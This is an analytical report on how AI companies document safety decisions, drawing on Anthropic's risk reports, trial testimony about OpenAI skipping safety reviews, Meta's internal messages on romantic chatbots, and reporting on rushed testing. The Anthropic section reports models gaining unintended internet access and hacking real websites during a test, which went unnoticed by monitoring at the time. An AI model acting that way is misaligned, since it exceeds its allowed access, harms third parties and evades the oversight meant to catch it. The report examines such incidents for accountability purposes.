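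This is a real attempt to weigh benefits against risks, but the conclusion is only two sentences long and gives no estimate of either. Anthropic explains that the risks are currently low and that the discussion of benefits may have to count for more if the risks rise. That is a sensible way to divide the effort, but it means the public has not yet seen how the company would argue for a release it considered seriously risky.

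The comparison is also too general to support a particular decision. Anthropic weighs the benefits of being a leading developer against the risks of its current models, but the same benefits would count in favour of almost any release. The company would not necessarily lose its position by delaying one model by two months. To justify a launch date, it would have to compare releasing now with releasing later, which the February report does not do. The report also does not review specific decisions, which Anthropic says is because it is the first report of its kind.

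Anthropic discusses competition in the report mostly as background. It says that some of its safety work depends on its "being a competitive frontier AI company", but that it would not preserve its position regardless of the consequences. It does not say how much revenue or time it could lose before that position was at risk. Its marginal-risk clause would have required a detailed comparison with competitors, but it did not apply in February because the company rated every risk as low.

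Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself contains a more candid statement about commercial pressure. It requires a public list of safety goals, called a roadmap, and Anthropic writes that work on these goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from other parts of the business. The company must publish whether it met each goal and discuss the ones it missed in future risk reports. If Anthropic also explained which priority it had put first, these explanations would be closer to decision records than the cost-benefit test is.

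In an April 2026 update on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for its previous models. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but it said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. That statement is close to a condition on future approvals, but it has no measurable limit like the 500 harmful requests in the invented case.

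Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This is the risk that models act against human intentions where the consequences could be severe.

The August report breaks that risk down more formally. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

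Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, if a failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, the remaining risk would be one ten-thousandth of the full harm. Anthropic argues that the quantities are small, using phrases such as "very unlikely" rather than numbers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. The formula also omits the benefits of a release and the downsides of delaying it.

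thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one of its own tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it went back through its records after the events at OpenAI. The argument for a low rating depends partly on monitoring, so this is evidence against one of its premises.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had no plans to sell an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more capable than its best released model. According to Axios, the company was not slowing development more broadly. Safety may have been the reason, but thezvi lists other possible reasons, including that Anthropic built Model 2 specifically for internal work or did not want to help competitors catch up. The 186-page report is a weak record of the decision because even a close reader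 has to guess why Anthropic made it.

An advantage of repeated reporting is that later editions can correct earlier ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters had been off for eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The February report may have described the safeguards as Anthropic understood them then, but a record made at the time can still be wrong about the facts.

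### Which decisions companies explain

The table compares the four cases with the contents of a full record.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Launch or withhold | Stop or continue | Release or hold back | Continue developing and releasing models |
| Risk evidence | Described without figures | Detailed, but much of it gathered later | Two shortcomings, no scores | Extensive |
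| Cost of delay | None | None for stopping the tests | None | None |
| Dissent | Testers' doubts, paraphrased | None | None | Staff comments kept private |
| Decider | "We" | On-call staff advised in June; nobody named for July | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy |
| Reasons | Users liked the update | None in June; repairs in July | Model fell short on scope and on reporting its work | Low risk and the benefits of a leading position |
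| Conditions | None | None | None | General plans to monitor risks |
| Follow-up | Behaviour problems can block a launch | New rules for pausing and restarting | None | Corrections in later reports |

None of the accounts includes a figure for the cost of delay. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such figures private, since they could reveal sales forecasts or launch plans to competitors. But reporting the risk in detail without the cost gives the impression that only the risk affected the decision.

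Companies also choose which decisions to explain, which skews the public record. OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o after withdrawing the update, and its account of the tests after Hugging Face had reported a break-in. Its explanation of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned an act of restraint, which reflected well on the company. A company would have little reason to publish anything about a launch that went ahead over an objection and caused no visible harm.

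Without those uneventful cases, it is hard to judge even the decisions that companies explain. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say whether testers had similar doubts about the others. Going ahead in April 2025 would look reasonable, despite the bad outcome, if testers had felt uneasy before, say, ten launches and nine had turned out well, but careless if six of the ten had gone badly.

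Anthropic's schedule reduces this problem because the company has to publish a risk report whether or not anything has gone wrong. It still decides what to include, and GovAI points out that the reports largely rely on self-reporting. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. That view depends on the company not leaving out the worst of what it knows, which readers cannot check from the reports.

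## Internal documents and testimony made public by lawsuits

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never have chosen to publish. In the US this happens during discovery, when each side must give the other the relevant documents it asks for. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions. Much of this material stays private, and the public mostly sees the parts that lawyers attach to court filings or show to a jury.

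In 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, revealed arguments about safety inside the two companies.

### How lawyers choose the evidence

Published depositions can omit large parts of the transcript. Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, in October 2025. The public version of his deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, skips from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300.

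Sutskever had written two critical memos for OpenAI's directors, one about Sam Altman and one about Greg Brockman, the company's president. Musk's lawyers had the 52-page memo about Altman but not the one about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer said Musk's lawyers had never asked for it, but they disputed this. OpenAI's lawyer then complained that Musk's side had highlighted passages in many of the documents it showed the witness, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confirmed that it had.

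The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the trial but only parts of the main depositions, according to The Verge's highlights of the case (2026). Reporters then chose which exhibits to cover. Fortune (2026) describes one that inspired many memes, a text exchange in which Altman asked a colleague whether things were moving "directionally good or bad" during his brief removal in 2023. The exchange does not concern how OpenAI reviewed its models.

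The opposing side can correct some of this by producing documents that help its case. OpenAI published a selection of its early emails, including a 2015 message in which Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. But neither side has much reason to produce records of a routine review in which the safety staff and the managers agreed.

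### Why OpenAI's safety reviews came up at trial

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit structure when he thought he could control it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

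The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers used OpenAI's safety reviews to argue that the company had neglected its mission and that Altman could not be trusted. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the wider debate about AI away from the jury. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) quotes her as telling the lawyers that "we aren't going to get into those issues". The trial therefore produced evidence about a few disputed episodes, and nobody tried to establish a full history of OpenAI's reviews.

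Two of those episodes involved the Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the company's board of directors.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026).

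Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people would reliably follow the safety process when it mattered more. Musk's side had called her as a witness, so her willingness to play down the danger makes her account more believable. Her account is much stronger evidence that OpenAI skipped a step than that anyone was at risk.

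*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a news summary rather than sworn evidence, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. It calls the reviewing body, apparently the same one, a joint safety committee with Microsoft. It also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

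Campbell described a deployment in India, while the news summary describes a test, which might have involved far fewer people. Neither account includes the number of users or the name of the person who let it go ahead. Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to release a search product quickly, but neither account shows that this was why the review came too late. A dated approval from Microsoft, or a message asking to skip the review queue, would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure.

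On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This helped OpenAI rebut Musk, who was presenting himself as the defender of safe AI, but it did not contradict what she had said about India. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the lawyers also asked her about the computing power AI development requires. She accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

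### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The second episode involved Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". According to The Verge's report on her testimony (2026), after speaking to Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

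The same allegation came up several times during the case, in different forms:

| Statement | Where it comes from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had said no review was needed | Murati's sworn testimony | She heard him say it |
| What he told her was untrue | Murati's sworn testimony | She checked with Kwon |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Sutskever's memo to directors, an exhibit | Murati's account and screenshots she supplied |
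| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | A question from Musk's lawyer to an expert witness | An assumption that the lawyer said he would prove |

Sutskever got the story in the memo from Murati, so the memo is not independent support for her account. He testified that he never spoke to Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, he said he did not know. At the time, he had thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. He had not changed his view of the facts, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

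The screenshots show messages written at the time, so they could be better evidence than the rest of the memo or the testimony. If any of the messages came from Kwon, they could confirm Murati's account independently of her memory. Sutskever wrote the rest of the memo to persuade the directors to dismiss Altman, and he chose his material for that purpose.

The most serious statement is in the last row of the table. Molo put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about facts Molo had asked him to assume, and had no first-hand knowledge of the release. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the judge later reminded the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

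Murati's quoted testimony does not establish everything Molo assumed. Even if Altman made a false statement about the lawyers' advice, the model could still have gone through a review. He might also have misunderstood what Kwon told him. A record of the Deployment Safety Board's meeting on GPT-4 Turbo, if there was one, would show whether the board reviewed the model. Kwon's advice would help show whether Altman misunderstood him, but written legal advice is often privileged, which means a company can usually keep it out of evidence.

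Murati had reasons to be both fair and unfair to Altman. She runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Under Threat of Perjury*, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman back after the directors fired him. She described her criticism as "completely management related", complaining that he undermined her in a difficult job. Her testimony is therefore better evidence of how he dealt with a safety check than of what she thought about the model's risks, and it doesn't establish whether he was in a hurry to launch.

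### What OpenAI's directors were told

The directors could oversee safety only if management kept them informed. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog of the trial. She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her, so her evidence should be treated with some caution, but it agrees with Toner's on this point.

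The contrast with Altman's 2015 email is striking, but it does not prove that he broke a rule. The email was a proposal, and only the bylaws could show whether OpenAI adopted it. Even if it did, people at the company may not have considered ChatGPT a technology that could endanger humanity.

Toner also gave reason to doubt the value of the Deployment Safety Board's reviews. She compared making AI models to alchemy, since there was no clear way to test whether they were safe, and said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. An early approval may therefore have given little assurance, and missing a review may have removed less protection than the committee's name suggests.

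Tasha McCauley, who resigned as a director after Altman's return in November 2023, described three groups of concerns about him: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour led to the firing, rather than any one action, so the firing does not show how the directors judged GPT-4 Turbo or the test in India.

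The witnesses were recalling events from several years earlier. At the trial, Zilis recalled some messages that she had not remembered in her deposition, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. That review may have made her answers more accurate, or the documents her side chose may have shaped them. In his deposition, Sutskever could not remember many things, such as which director had asked him for the memo.

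### OpenAI's answers and the verdict

Altman denied trying to mislead the directors. He spoke of "misunderstandings", a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Molo confronted him with the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. In these answers, he disputed the general charge of dishonesty but did not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers.

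OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that, in his experience, it had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after both of the disputed reviews, so his experience could not show what had happened in them.

In her closing argument, Eddy told the jury that all the documents supported Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Her main point was that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so she was not defending the safety reviews in detail. A few days earlier, a Bloomberg Law columnist (2026) had written that no "smoking-gun document" had yet appeared and that the case had become a contest of credibility.

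On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the verdict as "essentially on a technicality" and reported that Musk planned to appeal.

The time limit decided the case, so the court made no finding on whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review. The verdict does not clear the company of that allegation, and it is no reason to disbelieve Campbell or Murati.

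### Meta's romantic chatbots

The documents from New Mexico's case are closer to a record of a decision, because many are messages that employees sent while Meta was making it. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta for failing to protect children from sexual material and propositions. In January 2026, a court filing made public some of the emails and messages the state had obtained through discovery. A Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026) describes an argument over AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, which Meta released in early 2024.

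In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. He did not think it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Unlike the company accounts of decisions covered so far, these messages record the objection in the staff's own words, with names and a date.

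The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less direct. It comes from three documents, none of which he wrote:

- **A message from February 2024:** An employee, whose name the public copy hides, relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. He also thought adults should not be able to have romantic conversations with under-18 characters.
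- **A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024:** Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". He thought the company should present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship".
- **Messages between two employees in March 2024:** Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

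The last message is the most quotable of the three but the weakest evidence, because an employee was reporting what other managers had said about a decision they attributed to Zuckerberg. Those managers may have been passing on a clear instruction, or they may have used his name to end an argument. The meeting summary is probably better evidence because it was written to record what participants had said, though it still depends on how well the writer understood Zuckerberg.

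The attorney general argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg had directed that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

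The record partly supports both sides. According to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with the objection that Sinha and Davis had raised, but the staff seem to have lost the argument over parental controls. The March messages also mention work on romantic chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use, so Zuckerberg's limits for younger teenagers did not rule out all romantic conversations with minors.

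The *Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters. The limit that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted either never became an effective rule or failed in practice. Records of the launch review might show which happened and who, if anyone, noticed the problem.

The summary of the February meeting gives free choice rather than money as the reason for loosening the rules. Meta may have expected looser chatbots to attract more users, but the quoted passages contain no forecast of use or revenue. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, came closest to a business argument, and he used it to argue for caution. He worried that sexual conversations could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that. He also predicted a backlash.

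After Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's guidelines allowed romantic conversations with children, the company said that the approval had been a mistake. About a week before the filing became public, it withdrew teenagers' access to AI companions while it built a new version. Both decisions came after public criticism, so they do not show that the internal objections had persuaded anyone at the company.

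The state's case was due for trial in February 2026. It concerned children's safety on Meta's services as a whole, so a verdict for either side would not by itself establish who refused the parental controls or why.

### How often the safety staff lose

Documents from lawsuits preserve disagreement unusually well. Sutskever's memo, for example, records an accusation that OpenAI is unlikely to have published. Some of this evidence survives by luck. Sutskever sent his memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

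Like companies' own accounts, these documents are a poor guide to how often such conflicts happen and who usually wins them. Suppose safety staff object to 20 of a company's 100 launch decisions, and managers change their plans in 16 cases and overrule the staff in four. If a plaintiff sues over the four, readers of the filed documents will see the staff lose every time, although they won 80% of the arguments. If the company responds by publishing only the other 16 cases, it will give the opposite false impression.

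Lawsuits also expose some companies more than others, because internal documents come out when someone has a legal claim, the judge lets it proceed and the parties do not settle first. A developer that nobody has sued may look more careful than OpenAI or Meta only because its internal arguments are still private. The documents also come out long after the decisions they describe. The disputed decisions at both companies date from 2024 or earlier, before the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic use now.

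Working out what was normal would take a fuller set of records. At OpenAI, a useful start would be a list of every model sent to the Deployment Safety Board, with the dates of its review and launch, the safety board's advice and any objections. Outsiders could then see whether the test in India was an exception, and how often OpenAI moved a launch date because the safety board was not satisfied. The dispute over whether Musk had sued in time did not require such a list.

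## Accounts from insiders and reporters

Reporters can obtain documents that no court has ordered a company to hand over, and can interview employees who would never agree to testify. But they choose which documents to quote, and readers usually can't see the originals or find out who supplied them.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, the New Yorker published the most extensive account of this kind, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* The introduction to a podcast interview with the two reporters, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), gives its length as 16,000 words. Farrow said the work took a year and a half and more than 100 interviews, in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

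The reporters had two main sets of documents. The first was about 70 pages of workplace messages and personnel documents that Ilya Sutskever had compiled for the directors, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Musk's lawyers had only the 52-page memo about Altman, so the reporters may have seen more of Sutskever's material than the court did. The second set was more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took while he worked at OpenAI.

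Sutskever accused Altman of lying about safety protocols, probably referring at least partly to the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. His other complaints were about management, such as Altman offering the same job to two people. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. He collected the screenshots only after one or more of the independent directors asked for them, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. So although the messages date from the events they describe, he selected them afterwards. A law firm later reviewed the allegations but produced no written report, so there is no independent account to compare with his.

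Amodei's notes describe an earlier conflict between a safety promise and a business deal. Tech Brew reports that he wanted OpenAI to commit to "merge and assist". If another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person, OpenAI would stop competing and give that developer its resources. The commitment was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

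An investor would have had an obvious reason to use that veto, since a merger could have ended the business it had paid for. The episode is unusually easy to check because it depends on a contract. The signed agreement would show the veto's scope, and drafts might show who accepted it and whether anyone at OpenAI objected. Amodei wrote about the deal before he co-founded Anthropic, so competition with OpenAI cannot explain his account, although his quarrel with Altman might have affected it.

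Many of the interviews concerned Altman's character. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is having a really weird week* (2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI director who saw in him "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" about the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought Altman was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the changing stories in his sales pitches. If she is right, he may have believed some of the false statements that colleagues attributed to him. These opinions may help a reader decide how far to trust Altman's account of a safety review, but they don't show what happened in the review.

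Altman told the reporters that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work. According to Tech Brew, he added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster). An OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

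Altman also responded to the article in a blog post later that week, after an attack on his home, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. AIChief quotes him as regretting that he had been "conflict-averse" and had handled himself badly in the dispute with the previous board. He does not answer the allegations about the Microsoft veto or the computing power OpenAI had promised its safety researchers in any of these remarks.

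### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models). Four employees told the New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2%. According to Tech Brew, the team also had the company's oldest hardware.

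Citing about six anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) had already reported a large shortfall in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. OpenAI budgeted the team's computing power quarterly. Researchers could ask for extra processors between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati later criticised how Altman handled a safety check, so the people in these disputes cannot simply be classed as defenders or opponents of safety work.

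Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth. The figures in the New Yorker fall short of the first two readings but fit the third. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it and before the later years in which it might have made up the difference.

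The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company. The team may therefore have suffered because it lost its most influential defender. But another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which suggests that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority.

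Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement is valuable because he put his name to it and had led the team. But a refused request for processors shows only that managers preferred to use them for something else, which could have been a product launch or a different research project. The quarterly budgets would show what the team received, and the replies to its requests might show the managers' priorities. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

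### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before the over-agreeable update, is better documented because OpenAI answered some of the criticism in detail. In a *Washington Post* story carried by the Sun Journal, three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation said some safety staff had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in one week despite complaints from employees.

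OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on OpenAI's behalf, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again". Because he was defending the company, his agreement with its critics about the timing is good evidence that the schedule was tight.

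He also described preparations that make the week look less careless. In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be short, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

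The fallback plan was a real alternative, which most public accounts of a launch don't include. It also protected the launch date, because OpenAI would have had something to release whatever the test results. But the plan could work only if a week was long enough to find a serious problem and the advisory group had time to recognise it. The employees expected the model to pass, so they mainly complained that the company had treated the process as an afterthought.

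The party invitation would help show when OpenAI settled on a date, but it is weak evidence that the tests could not have changed the plan, because companies often organise events they may have to cancel. A message from April stating what result would trigger the fallback, and who would decide, would be much more useful.

The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes work by more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They worked from early March to late June, so some of the testing came after the launch. Held said OpenAI had initially delayed some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, which may explain part of the overlap. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the public began using the model.

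Later lawsuits used the compressed schedule to argue that OpenAI had put competition ahead of safety. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before Google presented new Gemini models. Other families made similar allegations that November. The anonymous employees had described pressure to meet a deadline, but the newspaper story did not attribute the deadline to a rival launch by Google, so the alleged motive needs separate evidence. The hurried tests were for dangers such as help with biological weapons, so more time for them might not have revealed how the model would treat a distressed teenager over months of conversation.

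### Reports of shorter testing in 2025

OpenAI had said it would allow more time in future, but complaints about short testing periods continued. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some staff and outside testers had only days to assess new models, down from months previously. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient testing, including automation. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and that more work might have drawn better performance from the model.

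METR's remark avoids several weaknesses of anonymous reporting, because a named organisation was describing its own work when the model came out. However, it covers only one outside evaluator's time with the model and doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had. Automation could also make a shorter test as thorough as a longer one. To tell whether OpenAI had given up safety for speed, a reader would need the original test plan and a list of what the testers dropped or cut short, and why.

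### Who talks to reporters

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. At the time, departing employees had to sign an agreement that allowed OpenAI to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. The threat could have kept people quiet even if it was never enforced, so other former employees' silence from that period is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

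Anonymity also makes it hard to count witnesses. The Superalignment team had only about 25 people when it closed, so some of the New Yorker's four sources may have been among Kahn's six. Two articles that agree might therefore rely on the same people. Readers can be more confident when accounts from opposing sides agree, as they do about the tight GPT-4o schedule.

Several of the best-known critics went on to compete with OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei both left to found AI companies, and that Murati now runs one too. But some of their criticism came earlier. Fortune (2025), citing reporting by Karen Hao, says that Murati told staff in 2023, while she was still OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Competition is therefore a poor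 explanation for that remark, though it was a judgment about Altman as a leader and wasn't tied to a particular launch.

Nearly all these accounts are about OpenAI. Its public conflicts gave an unusual number of people a reason to talk and gave reporters more leads. Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI may have fewer disputes about safety, or their employees may be more loyal or more afraid. The number of published leaks is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

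### Why a staff survey would help

No one appears to have published results from a systematic survey of staff at the leading developers about launch pressure, dissent or safety culture. Researchers could use such a survey to put the same questions to people who never contact a reporter, including those who think their employer handles safety well.

For the closest existing exercise, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers about their whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report wrongdoing. OpenAI supplied links to a public policy, xAI said its policy was private, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. These replies show which policies companies say they have, but not whether employees would dare to use them. The appeal *Call on AI Companies* refers to interviews in which many current and former insiders did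 not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system.

A more relevant survey is under way. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, developed it with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employer evaluates concerns. AIWI has promised a report. The results may not show whether OpenAI's problems are typical, because AIWI says it will not compare companies and respondents need not name their employer.

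Anonymity is a difficulty here as well, because the organisers must confirm that respondents work in AI without learning who they are. AIWI plans to ask about trivial details that only insiders would know and to look for inconsistent answers. Companies may also resist. AIWI told Transformer, for the article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

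A voluntary survey can also mislead if unhappy employees are more likely to answer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, and 100 of them think it rushes its safety reviews. If 60 of those 100 respond, but only 90 of the other 900 do, then 40% of respondents will report rushed reviews, although only 10% of the staff believe it. Fear of exposure could instead discourage employees with concerns from answering, so that the survey understates how many there are.

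A better study would survey everyone who worked on a particular release and report how many replied. The questions would cover whether they had enough time, whether they objected, whether they did so in writing and what happened next. Repeating the survey after each launch, including the uneventful ones, would show whether the GPT-4o schedule was unusual. The answers could also point to written objections that should be in the company's files.

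## Board minutes and what courts and attorneys general can demand

Shareholders, judges and attorneys general can sometimes force a company to hand over internal records, and they usually start with board minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts have let shareholders sue directors in two well-known cases, largely because the boards' papers hardly mentioned safety.

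### The duty to oversee

Directors' duty of oversight is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they must not ignore its warnings. *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, by the law firm Foley, explains that making no attempt to set up such a system is bad faith and breaches the duty of loyalty. A Delaware company can shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

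Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They must usually first persuade a judge that asking the board to sue would be pointless, for instance because most of the directors could be liable. They need specific facts to show this before discovery begins, so the case often depends on what is in the minutes.

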